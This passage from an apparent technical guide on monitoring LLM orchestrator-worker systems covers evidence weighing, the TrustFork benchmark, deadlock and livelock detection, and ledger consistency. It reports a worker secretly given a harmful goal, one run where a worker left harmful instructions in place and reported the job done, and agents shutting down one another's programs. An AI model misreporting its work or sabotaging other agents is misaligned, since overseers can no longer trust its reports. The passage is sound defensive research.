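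*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, says that reports are usually combined by having a model summarize them, an approach it calls "lossy and uncalibrated". None of the methods it covers explicitly tracks how uncertain each worker's claim is. A simple precaution is to copy caveats word for word into the ledger, next to the figures they qualify.

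Ignoring evidence may be a bigger problem than misreading it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists 1,709 instances in which agents handled evidence badly. In 300 of them, agents had a relevant result but ignored it or didn't share it. Based on the counts for the other categories, at most 14 were misreadings. But these figures cover all kinds of agents, so they don't show how often orchestrators make either mistake.

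An orchestrator may also read a report correctly and reject it. In *Lost in Delegation*, a worker correctly reported that a novel was published in 2016, but the orchestrator believed the year was 2022 and concluded that the "subagent is wrong". A monitor can flag any claim in the final answer that contradicts a report without citing another source.

### A correct answer in the minority

*OrchestraBench* cites an experiment from *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) to show how much accuracy a group of models can lose. Four models answered difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond as equals, saw one another's answers and voted for the best one. At least one model was right on 95.5% of the questions, but the group's answer was right on only 87.4%. *OrchestraBench* quotes both figures correctly, but no orchestrator read reports in the experiment, and the component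 that *Beyond the Strongest LLM* calls the orchestrator only ran the procedure.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the group got 173 right and 25 wrong. For 16 of those 25, at least one model had the correct answer, and for 11 of the 16 only one did. To get those 11 right, the group would have had to side with one model against the other three.

Reaching 95.5% would have required knowing which model was right every time. Even if four models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). The 8-percentage-point gap is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could add, and a realistic gain is probably smaller.

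One question was how many of six stars an instrument could detect. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that Canopus would be too bright for the detector and correctly answered two. The other three models answered three. The group chose Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, and the recorded reason was that Gemini had noticed Canopus was too bright. According to the paper, only Claude had taken this into account. If so, someone could have caught the mistake by comparing the recorded reason with Gemini's answer, without knowing any astronomy.

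The models also influenced one another. When they could see who had written each answer, GPT-5's share of wins rose from 29.8% to 40.9%. When they could see the votes already cast, the answer with the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. But seeing other answers sometimes helped. On a question about a quasar, Claude recalculated and corrected its answer after seeing that the models disagreed. An orchestrator can get some of the benefits of both independence and comparison by collecting answers independently before showing workers where they differ.

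*DynaFlow* (2026) describes a similar loss in a system that does have a main agent. In some of its failures on GPQA-Diamond, the system lost or overrode correct intermediate results while checking them and writing the final answer.

### Dangerous advice in TrustFork

Mao and colleagues built a benchmark, TrustFork, to test whose advice an orchestrator follows when one worker's advice is dangerous. Each of its 1,890 tasks contained a hidden hazard, such as an installed add-on that would delete files. The researchers secretly gave one of the orchestrator's four workers a goal that led to bad advice, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator could change files only by authorising a worker to do it. Some tasks required it to consult two workers or all four, and others let it choose how many.

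Eight models acted as orchestrators in up to three harnesses each (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), making 16 systems. In 27,826 of 30,240 attempted runs (92%), the orchestrator consulted the required number of workers and the run counted as valid.

For each run, the researchers recorded who got the work, who verified it, whose advice the orchestrator adopted and who carried out the action. These can be different workers, so a correct review may not change the outcome. In one run, a user wanted documentation for an add-on that contained harmful instructions. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave worker A, a model from its own family, permission to change files. It made worker B a read-only reviewer with no power to stop A. B correctly warned that the harmful instructions were still active. The orchestrator passed the review to A, which left the instructions in place and reported that the job was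 done.

The orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another worker contradicted it. This is an unweighted average across 16 systems, whose rates ranged from 48.0% to 100.0%. Such cases are probably a small share of all runs, since the researchers list only 760 in which a worker kept its authority after a contradiction. Workers often did not contradict each other. In OpenCode, 48.8% of tasks produced no evidence against any response even when the orchestrator consulted all four workers.

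Consulting more workers helped less than one might expect. Among OpenCode tasks in which at least one worker gave unsafe advice, orchestrators adopted it in 63.8% when they could choose how many workers to consult, and in 33.5% when they had to consult all four. But the share of tasks in which the danger spread fell by only five percentage points. The extra workers provided more evidence both for and against the risky response. When orchestrators consulted all four and one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks and decided the outcome in 25.0%. If both are shares of the same tasks, the safer response did not decide the outcome in about 70% of the tasks where it was available.

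When the orchestrator revised its judgement before the first action, the danger spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it did so after. Once a worker had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. A monitor therefore has to compare the reports before the orchestrator authorises an action.

The harness also affected how often a safer response reached the orchestrator. This happened in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode and 51.3% in Pi, but only 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had started every requested worker. A reviewer should check the log to see whether a report arrived before blaming the orchestrator for ignoring it.

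These figures measure how orchestrators react to a worker with a planted bad goal, not how often ordinary workers give dangerous advice. They also depend on the judgments of a model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a sample of 96 runs, its judgments about whether the orchestrator had followed a contradicted worker matched those of human experts 92.7% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.72).

### The effect of changed labels

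The orchestrator saw a label for each worker. Depending on the task, the label hid the worker's identity or gave its model name, its capability tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. In some tasks the researchers swapped or reversed the labels, with these results in OpenCode:

| Label | What happened | True labels | False labels |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
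| Model family | The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Model family | The risky worker got work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Model family | The risky response governed the action | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | The risky worker got work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Model name | The orchestrator adopted the risky response | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Capability tier | The orchestrator consulted the risky worker first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
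| Capability tier | The risky response governed the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

The labels strongly affected whom the orchestrator consulted, but had a smaller effect on who acted. Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone. In their side-by-side examples, though, the worker models changed along with the labels, so the workers may explain part of the difference.

### Why low harm can hide poor use of evidence

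Two of the orchestrators that most often acted on contradicted responses also had the lowest final harm scores in OpenCode. Kimi-K3 acted on the contradicted response 92.0% of the time and scored 12.6 for final harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Kimi-K2.6 acted on it every time and scored 13.6. GPT-5.6-Sol acted on it only 48.6% of the time but scored 20.5.

The harm score is an average over all runs, while the misuse rate covers only runs with a contradiction. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a contradiction, and the orchestrator follows the risky worker in 18 of them. It has then misused the evidence in 90% of the runs with a contradiction. If half of those 18 runs end badly, only 0.9% of all runs end badly as a result.

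Bad advice doesn't always lead to damage, either. In one run, Kimi-K3 gave the most weight to the risky worker's response and left another worker's safety checklist out of its comparison, but it still refused the dangerous step, so the final harm was zero. Similarly, if plant 7 had stood idle throughout 2025, entering 0 for "no data found" would have produced the correct total by luck. The orchestrator would have made the same mistake, but checking only the total would not have revealed it.

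### Three defences compared

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. One replaced the identity labels with neutral letters. Another kept the labels and certified that they were genuine. The last blocked every change to files until the worker had made a fresh read-only check. The table gives two of the eight measures of failure, where lower is better, and the time per task:

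| Harness | Defence | Failure to act on new evidence | Final harm | Seconds per task |
| :- | :- | -: | -: | -: |
| OpenCode | None | 14.0 | 17.6 | 153 |
| OpenCode | Hide labels | 12.8 | 18.1 | 270 |
| OpenCode | Certify labels | 16.0 | 24.1 | 266 |
| OpenCode | Check first | 11.9 | 17.3 | 341 |
| OpenClaw | None | 25.5 | 16.7 | 285 |
| OpenClaw | Hide labels | 21.7 | 14.4 | 287 |
| OpenClaw | Certify labels | 25.9 | 16.9 | 269 |
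| OpenClaw | Check first | 27.7 | 17.7 | 370 |
| Pi | None | 13.8 | 20.6 | 132 |
| Pi | Hide labels | 10.9 | 22.1 | 160 |
| Pi | Certify labels | 12.4 | 23.4 | 139 |
| Pi | Check first | 12.9 | 21.6 | 187 |

Across all eight measures and three harnesses, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 results, checking first improved 14, and certifying the labels improved 11. But hiding the labels lowered final harm only in OpenClaw and raised it slightly in the other two harnesses. None of the defences reduced harm in every harness, and differences of a point or two may be noise.

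Certified labels increased harm everywhere. The researchers attribute this to certification making a label more credible, even though a genuine label is no evidence that the worker's advice is sound. Checking first made six of the eight measures worse in OpenClaw, where safer responses seldom reached the orchestrator. A supervisor can reasonably start by hiding the labels, but the harness also has to deliver the reports to the orchestrator.

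### Why more distrust is no general cure

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that show why it would not be enough for an orchestrator to trust its workers less.

The listener in the experiment with unreliable scouts resembles an orchestrator, except that it assigns no work. It makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it can't observe. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. The reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report, but nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

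In the other experiment, four agents running the same model discuss a choice between two options without an orchestrator, such as which candidate to hire, and then vote. The facts they all have favour the wrong option, but individual agents have other facts that should settle the choice in favour of the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' main difficulty was sharing and weighing the facts. This suggests that workers should report their conclusions along with the facts behind them.

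More suspicion would help the listener catch the lying scout, but it would also make a group more likely to dismiss the one agent with a decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that turning up distrust to fix one problem makes the other worse. The same thing can happen when four workers disagree about plant 12, which emitted 300 tonnes:

| Reports | Follow the majority | Follow the lone worker | Open the current file |
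| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Three workers read an old copy and report 100, one reads the current file and reports 300 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Three workers read the current file and report 300, one invents 100 | Right | Wrong | Right |

No fixed level of trust works in both cases, because the reports alone don't show who read the current file.

When most reports are true, a wary orchestrator can also reject more true reports than false ones. Suppose 10 out of 200 reports are false, and the orchestrator rejects 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. It then rejects 8 false reports and 19 true ones. If it opened the source file each time instead of rejecting the report, it would spend some time checking the 19 true reports but lose no information.

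## Detecting deadlock, endless loops and wrong stopping

Checks on worker reports don't help if a report never arrives. Suppose the files for plants 7, 8 and 9 list emissions for both 2024 and 2025, and worker C's assignment doesn't give the year. C asks the orchestrator which year to use and waits for the answer. But the orchestrator reads no messages until all four reports have arrived. Workers A, B and D report 300, 300 and 500 tonnes, so the ledger shows 1,100 tonnes and one open row, and it still shows the same an hour later.

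This is a deadlock, in which agents wait for one another and none can proceed. A supervisor has to tell it apart from four other conditions, because each needs a different response:

| Condition | In the plant job | Sign in the log | Response |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Slow worker | C is still reading a long file | C's tool call is running, and C isn't waiting for another agent | Keep waiting, up to a limit |
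| Deadlock | C waits for an answer and the orchestrator waits for C | The waits form a circle and neither agent acts | Break one of the waits |
| Livelock | C and the orchestrator keep discussing the year without settling it | Messages continue, but no new figure passes a check | Rewrite the assignment or call a person |
| Stopping too early | The orchestrator returns 1,100 tonnes as the company's total | The run has ended with an open row | Block the answer |
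| Failing to stop | All twelve figures are verified, but the orchestrator starts another round of checks | No row is open, but work continues | Return the answer |

A supervisor can't tell a slow worker from a deadlock by elapsed time. *Correct Black-Box Monitors for Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Rowicki, Francalanza and Scalas, 2025) points out that people easily mistake a deadlock for a temporary slowdown when a system is busy and some requests time out anyway. A slow worker eventually finishes, but in the paper's model a deadlock lasts forever, because each agent in it could be freed only by another stuck agent.

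### Four conditions for a deadlock

Computer scientists first studied deadlock among programs that compete for resources such as files or printers. Textbooks give four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one program at a time can use a resource.
- **Hold and wait:** a program keeps the resources it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nothing can take a resource away from the program that holds it.
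- **Circular wait:** each program in a circle waits for a resource that the next one holds.

Suppose two workers each have to update a ledger file and a summary file. One locks the ledger and waits for the summary, while the other locks the summary and waits for the ledger. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that compete for shared resources, cites two classical remedies. Either every agent takes the resources in the same fixed order, or one agent takes them in the reverse order from the rest. These two workers already lock the files in opposite orders, so the fixed order is the remedy that applies. Both lock the ledger first, and whichever comes second waits without holding either file.

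Locks are a particular problem for language-model agents because their tasks are long. *CoAgent* (2026), a study of agents working on shared data at the same time, notes that two-phase locking, a standard database method, would make an agent hold its locks for its entire task. Every other agent that needs the same data would have to wait.

The workers in the plant job only read files, so they need no locks. Their deadlock is over a message, but the same conditions apply. Only the orchestrator can answer C's question, C keeps its unfinished part while it waits, nothing interrupts C's wait or the orchestrator's, and each is waiting for the other.

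### The wait-for graph

A wait-for graph has a node for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for. In words, the graph for the stuck plant job is:

> The orchestrator waits for C's report → C waits for the orchestrator's answer → the orchestrator waits for C's report.

Software can search such a graph for cycles while the agents run. In *SyncPlan* (2026), a language model writes plans for a team, with steps such as waiting for a teammate to arrive. The system searches the graph at every time step and has the model write a new plan if it finds a cycle.

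A circle proves a deadlock only if each agent needs a reply from everyone it is waiting for. If the orchestrator can continue after any one report, A's report will wake it, and it can then read C's question. If all four workers ask about the year and wait, the orchestrator is stuck either way:

| | Orchestrator needs all four reports | Orchestrator needs any one report |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Only C asks and waits | Deadlock | No deadlock |
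| All four workers ask and wait | Deadlock | Deadlock |

The harness can handle both kinds of waiting with one procedure. It first marks as free every agent that can act. It then marks a waiting agent as free if all the agents it waits for are free, or if at least one is free when it needs only one reply. It repeats this second step until nothing changes. Any agent still unmarked is in a deadlock or stuck behind one. The procedure assumes that a free agent will eventually reply, so it can't detect a worker that loops forever.

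### Repairing the plant job

The supervisor has four ways out:

| Repair | What happens | Answer | Drawback |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Answer questions while waiting | The orchestrator reads C's question and replies "2025" | 1,400 tonnes | The harness must be able to wake the orchestrator during a wait |
| Set a time limit | The orchestrator wakes after ten minutes, reads the question and replies | 1,400 tonnes | The job loses ten minutes, and the limit also interrupts waits for slow workers |
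| Cancel the worker | A new worker receives C's assignment with the year added | 1,400 tonnes | C's work is lost |
| Accept a partial result | The orchestrator gives the sum for nine plants and names the three that are missing | 1,100 tonnes for nine plants | The user doesn't get the total |

Answering questions is the best repair here because it gives C what it needs and keeps its work. A time limit is still useful for waits nobody foresaw. If the supervisor cancels C, the harness has to discard anything C sends afterwards, or the orchestrator may count plants 7 to 9 twice.

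Some systems avoid this deadlock because their workers can't ask a question and wait. If a worker can send only a final report, C has to guess the year or return the question as its report. The run then continues, but the orchestrator has to recognise that it has received a question instead of a result.

Every worker looks healthy throughout the deadlock. A, B and D have returned correct reports. C has sensibly asked a question instead of guessing, and its status is "waiting for a reply". No tool has failed and no process has crashed. The orchestrator's status, "waiting for worker C", is also normal. The fault is visible only when someone compares the two statuses, so a dashboard that shows each agent separately could stay green.

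### What a monitor can prove from messages alone

Rowicki and colleagues studied services, which are programs that send one another requests and wait for responses. They placed a monitor beside each service. A monitor sees the messages that enter and leave its service but nothing inside it, and it can send small messages called probes to other monitors.

With an orchestrator and a single worker, C, the method would work like this:

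1. The orchestrator sends C an assignment and waits. The orchestrator's monitor creates a probe with a unique number, say 17.
2. C sends the orchestrator a question and waits.
3. The orchestrator's monitor sees a request arrive from C while the orchestrator is itself waiting, so it sends probe 17 to C's monitor.
4. C's monitor knows that C is waiting too. It forwards the probe to the monitor of every agent that is waiting for C, which here is only the orchestrator.
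5. The orchestrator's monitor receives its own probe back and reports a deadlock.

If C's report had reached the orchestrator before the probe returned, the monitor would have cancelled probe 17 and raised no alarm.

Proofs checked with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, show that this method never reports a deadlock that doesn't exist and never reaches a state where it can no longer report a real one. The monitors will also eventually report every deadlock if each component keeps getting a turn to run, but Coq has not checked this last step of the proof.

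The proofs also assume that each service handles one request at a time, waits for only one response at a time, and eventually finishes its own computation. The plant job breaks the second assumption, since the orchestrator waits for four reports at once. Rowicki and colleagues have preliminary results suggesting that small changes would cover waiting for all replies. Covering a wait for any one reply is harder, because a monitor that observes only messages can't easily detect that one reply would be enough. Time limits are also an open problem, since a monitor may not detect that its service has stopped waiting. Adding a time limit to the plant job therefore makes it safer in practice but takes it further outside the assumptions of the proofs.

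Their model also labels every message as a request, a response or a notice that needs no reply. Language-model agents write prose, so a message like "I wasn't sure which year you meant" could be a question or a caveat. The harness should make a worker mark a message as a question if the worker intends to wait for the answer.

Message delays can cause false alarms in a less careful design. The researchers first tried sending probes in the opposite direction, from a waiting service to the one it was waiting for, but found a counterexample in which service A waits for B and B waits for C. C sends B its response and then sends A a request. While the response is still in transit, B's probe can travel through C and A and back to B, so B's monitor reports a deadlock even though the response is about to unblock B. A harness that builds its graph from statuses collected at different moments could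 make the same mistake, so it should check for undelivered messages before it cancels any agent.

In tests with 16 to 11,000 services, the monitors' forwarding tripled the number of messages, though most of the extra ones added little load. Waiting a few seconds before sending a probe removed most of the probe traffic but delayed the alarm. With a five-second delay, the monitors took until the eight-second mark to report a deadlock that had formed at about three seconds. The researchers tested this variant but did not prove it correct.

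An orchestrated run usually doesn't need separate monitors. Rowicki and colleagues designed them for large systems with no central component, and acknowledge that a central supervisor may be feasible for small ones. A harness that passes all the messages between an orchestrator and four workers can keep the whole graph itself.

### Designs that rule out deadlock

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) argues that agents in one design can't deadlock. The design uses SPELL, a programming language in which a model writes the program that controls its own next turn. When one SPELL agent sends another a message and sleeps until it gets a reply, the message wakes the recipient. If the recipient then goes to sleep, the sender wakes up. In the plant job, C's question would wake the orchestrator, which would see it before doing anything else.

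The argument uses the wait-for graph, in which an arrow points from each waiting agent to the agent it is waiting for. When an agent messages another and starts waiting for it, the graph gains an arrow from the sender to the recipient. But the message also wakes the recipient, which removes any arrows leading from it. The new arrow therefore ends at an agent that isn't waiting for anyone, so it can't complete a cycle.

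This is an informal argument about version 0.1.0 of SPELL, and O'Connor has since revised the messaging rules. The argument assumes that two almost simultaneous events can't put the system in a state the rules forbid, and O'Connor says only that the implementation "appears to accomplish this". It covers agents that wait for one another's messages, but not background computations, which can still block each other forever. The design has also had little practical testing with several agents. On O'Connor's benchmarks, agents tried to delegate only twice, and both attempts probably did harm.

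Waking an agent also doesn't guarantee that it will do anything useful. The orchestrator could wake, ignore C's question, ask C for its report and go back to sleep. C would then wake and ask about the year again. The two could repeat this indefinitely, in a livelock instead of a deadlock.

In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) describe a method in which a developer writes one overall plan of who sends messages to whom, and software turns it into a separate program for each agent. They prove that these programs cannot deadlock, whatever the models write in their messages. The same guarantee holds when a model draws up the plan during a run. The guarantee covers the order of messages, not their content. An agent can ask another agent a question only if the plan includes a step for the question and its answer.

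### Few documented deadlocks in deployed systems

Published accounts of deadlocks in deployed language-model systems are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests and analyses of code. Deadlocks may be more common than the published accounts suggest, because a deadlock produces no error message and a time limit may end it before anyone investigates, leaving only a timeout in the log.

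Many systems may also avoid deadlock because their agents don't have to hold a lock while waiting for another agent. According to *CoAgent*, current systems run one agent at a time, give each agent its own part of the data to change, or give each a separate copy and merge the copies at the end.

Public bug reports from software projects may provide better evidence. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collects reports from four projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI, and selects bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way. A deadlock that starts when a worker asks an unexpected question would be one such bug.

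### Measuring progress by verified results

Livelock is harder to recognise than deadlock because the agents keep working. Suppose the orchestrator does read C's question and replies "use the latest complete year". C asks whether 2025 counts as complete, the orchestrator tells it to check the company's policy, and C asks where the policy is. After half an hour they have exchanged 75 messages, but the number of plants with a verified figure is still nine.

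A monitor should therefore measure progress by changes in verified results. For the plant job, it would count the plants whose figure the harness has matched to the correct year in the source file. Each plant counts once, so a ledger row that keeps changing between 100 and 300 tonnes adds nothing to the count. In open-ended work, ruling something out can also count if the agent records the evidence. A worker makes progress when it searches a folder and shows that plant 7's file isn't there, but not when it repeats the search.

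A system can avoid deadlock without making progress. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested language models on a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. With five philosophers, the model Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 even though no philosopher ate, because the scoring gave a bonus for avoiding deadlock regardless of whether anyone ate.

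Counting requests can make a run look far more productive than it is. In one of Anthropic's experiments of August 2026, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

In another experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They proposed changes to the shared code as pull requests, which take effect only when someone merges them. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

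Newer models merged most of their changes, but merging doesn't show that the changes work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 merged its changes and also shared code. All the groups still produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace no person could follow. The number of parts of the game a human tester could play would have been a better measure.

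These were groups of peers, so the results are weak evidence of how often an orchestrator and its workers end up in a livelock. One version of the instructions named an agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the games. Anthropic also averaged its merging figures over all versions of the instructions, so they don't show whether having a CEO reduced conflicts. Giving an agent a title in its prompt also doesn't necessarily make it an orchestrator whose harness lets it hold back work or stop a worker.

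Conflicting assignments can produce a livelock too. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents repeatedly shut down one another's versions, and some runs had not settled after four hours. An orchestrator could cause the same conflict by giving workers incompatible goals, and each worker's log would contain a series of successful installations.

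### Catching loops

Simple rules catch some loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a cap on the number of steps, a check for repeated tool calls with identical inputs, and an alarm if the agent's state hasn't changed for a set number of steps. The check for repeated calls misses C's questions about the year because each one is worded differently. It can also stop a worker that has good reason to check every minute whether a file has arrived.

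Common frameworks use rules of this kind. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), which proposes a monitor that runs alongside an agent, LangGraph stops after 25 steps by default, AutoGen can stop at a message or token limit, and OpenHands looks for five patterns of being stuck. None of them tests whether differently worded messages mean the same thing. Counting verified results avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on the messages' content.

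Developers can also look for missing limits before a run. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches an agent's code for loops that can repeat costly operations without an effective limit, and applied it to 6,549 repositories. A missing setting isn't always a fault, though, because another mechanism may end the loop. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), which proposes a formal language for describing agents, examined 663 configurations and found six such mechanisms, including some built into the framework.

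### Checking that the job is really finished

MAST's figures for repeated steps, missed stopping conditions and premature endings suggest that agents often misjudge when to stop. Harnesses can add to the problem, because many end a run when the model replies without requesting a tool. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined the code of OpenHands and found that such a reply sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. OpenHands has a separate status for stuck agents, but it still marks a run as "finished" if the model replies without requesting a tool halfway through the task.

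In the plant job, the orchestrator might write "I am still waiting for worker C" and request no tool. A rule like this would then end the run as a success, with 1,100 tonnes in the ledger.

The harness should therefore be able to refuse when the orchestrator asks to end a run. It accepts the answer if each of the twelve plants has a verified figure or is listed in the answer as missing one. Otherwise it returns the list of open parts to the orchestrator. The same list helps stop runs that would otherwise continue too long. Once all twelve figures have passed their checks, the harness can refuse to start more workers unless the orchestrator gives a new reason.

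If an agent can't complete its job, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that it explain what it has done, why it stopped and what would help, and that it save its state so the work can resume.

### Setting time and step limits

A supervisor can base limits on the logs of earlier successful runs. Suppose 95% of workers that handle three plants finish within 10 minutes and 99% within 20. Each run has four workers, and their times are independent. The chance that at least one healthy worker exceeds the limit is:

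1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5% with a limit of 10 minutes

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% with a limit of 20 minutes

Now suppose that 10 out of 1,000 runs deadlock and the other 990 are healthy:

| Time limit | Healthy runs with an alarm | Deadlocked runs with an alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 10 minutes | 184 | 10 | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 39 | 10 | 20% |

The shorter limit finds each deadlock 10 minutes sooner, saving 100 minutes in all, but it raises 145 more false alarms. If every alarm cancels a worker and wastes four minutes of work, those extra alarms waste 580 minutes, so the longer limit is better. The shorter limit is better if the harness responds to an alarm only with a five-second check of the wait-for graph, because the extra checks then take about 12 minutes in total.

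The figures are invented, and published measurements of the harm false alarms do in these systems are hard to find, but the calculation suggests using two limits. At the early limit, the harness checks which agents are waiting for which others, looks for unread questions, and compares the number of verified results with the number at the last check. It cancels a worker or returns a partial answer only at the later limit.

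The limits also have to be consistent with each other. If the orchestrator stops waiting after 10 minutes but a worker may run for 15, the orchestrator can give up on a worker that would have reported in time. Step limits also need some slack. In the error-free plant run, the orchestrator accepted D's report at step 22. With a cap of 25 steps for the whole run, one question from C and its answer could end a healthy job.

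## Checking and restoring the record of the system's state

A harness that ends a run only when the ledger has no open rows can still return a wrong total if the ledger is wrong. Suppose worker B crashes before it reports on plants 4 to 6, and the orchestrator marks them as finished anyway. No row is open, so the harness accepts the sum of the other reports, 300 + 300 + 500 = 1,100 tonnes.

To find this error, a supervisor has to distinguish three things that agree when a run goes well. The state of the world is what the workers have done and what the files now contain. The ledger is the record of the work. The orchestrator's context is the text the model receives for its next decision, which might not include the current ledger.

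### How the three come apart

Each of these events can make them disagree in the plant job:

| Event | State of the world | Ledger | Orchestrator's context |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A model summarises a long history | B has crashed without reporting | Plants 4–6 finished | "A and B have finished" |
| The orchestrator's process restarts | D has reported 500 tonnes | Plants 10–12 assigned, as at the last save | Nothing after the last save |
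| Two workers save the ledger at once | A and B have both reported | B's row finished, A's row open | Depends on when the orchestrator last read the ledger |
| A report arrives after a change of plan | B and its replacement have both reported | Two reports for plants 4–6 | B's part now belongs to the replacement |

A summary can lose a detail that matters only later. In the test system built by Zhu and colleagues, the orchestrator checks each worker's reply and writes a short summary of it, and it has only that summary when it plans the next step. In a sample run, a worker read a company's regional figures for both 2018 and 2017. The orchestrator reduced them to "Europe=4928, Total=12226", without a year. The final answer, 40.31% for 2018, was correct, but the orchestrator could not have answered a follow-up question about 2017 from that summary.

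A restart does more damage if the ledger exists only in the process's memory. AWS warns that if such a process fails, it loses the coordination context and disrupts every agent at once. Saving the ledger to disk limits the loss to updates made since the last save.

In systems that let workers update the ledger themselves, one worker's save can erase another's change. For example, workers A and B might both load the ledger while their rows are still marked unfinished. A marks its own row as finished and saves the whole file. B then does the same with its older copy, which erases A's change. The harness can prevent this by numbering each version of the ledger and rejecting any save based on an old one.

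Numbering every assignment also lets the harness detect that B's late report is for an assignment the orchestrator has since withdrawn, and so avoid counting plants 4 to 6 twice.

### Problem reports from 21 open-source projects

Developers regularly run into such problems. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) sorted 944 closed reports from the public issue pages of 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The two largest categories were orchestration and execution (22.0% of the reports) and memory and state management (14.7%).

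The second category contains about 139 reports. In 42 of them, agents lost context they should have shared, and in 36, they saw inconsistent versions of the state. One user found that an agent often couldn't see items the previous agent had stored. In the same project, updates from agents running in parallel were missing from the final state. Another system randomly failed to retrieve its checkpoints.

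These are shares of problem reports, not of runs, so they don't show how often state goes wrong. The filtering also probably missed many relevant reports. A language model cut 22,848 reports to 2,335, and a researcher then kept 944, about 4% of the original collection. But in two random trial samples, people had judged 11 of 100 and 102 of 500 reports relevant. At those rates, the full collection would contain between about 2,500 and 4,700 relevant reports.

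The boundary between the two categories is also blurred, since both include a type called "context loss". The percentages are a reasonable sign of where developers have trouble, but small differences between categories mean little. The researchers could extract a solution from only 43.2% of the memory and state reports.

### Comparing the ledger with stored results

In the run with the crashed worker, the harness has stored three reports and one error message. A script can find the false entry by looking up the stored result for each row of the ledger:

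| Plants | Status in the ledger | Stored result | Agreement |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1–3 | Finished | A's report, 300 tonnes | Yes |
| 4–6 | Finished | None, B ended with an error | **No** |
| 7–9 | Finished | C's report, 300 tonnes | Yes |
| 10–12 | Finished | D's report, 500 tonnes | Yes |

The script should also look for stored reports whose row is still open. That would let it find D's report after a restart. The script needs no model calls, so the harness can run it after every summary, restart and change of plan, and again before the final answer.

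The ledger and the stored results can match and still be out of date, for example if someone corrects plant 5's file after B's replacement has read it. To detect this, the harness can save a hash of each file when a worker opens it and compare that hash with the file's current one before the orchestrator answers.

After each summary of the orchestrator's context, the harness can insert the current ledger into the orchestrator's input, so the summary doesn't have to describe which parts are finished. The harness can also reserve the status "finished" for itself and assign it only when a valid report exists. This would have kept the false entry for plants 4 to 6 out of the ledger.

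### From Magentic-One's ledgers to durable state

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an influential early design, relied on the orchestrator to judge its own progress and gave it two ledgers. The task ledger held known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses and a plan. In the progress ledger, the orchestrator answered five questions at each step: whether the task was complete, whether the team was repeating itself, whether the team was making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do.

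The orchestrator also counted steps on which the team was looping or making no progress. When the count exceeded a limit of 2 or less, it reflected on what had gone wrong, updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan. All agents then cleared their contexts. This removed old clutter, but the new attempt started from the orchestrator's task ledger, including any errors in it.

When the researchers replaced this orchestrator with a simple one, performance on the GAIA questions fell by 31%. They attribute the drop to the missing ledgers, but the simple orchestrator also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions for the other agents, so the experiment can't isolate the ledgers' contribution. It also didn't test whether the ledgers' entries were true. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a later system with a similar progress ledger, added an outside check by asking the user to approve each new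 plan.

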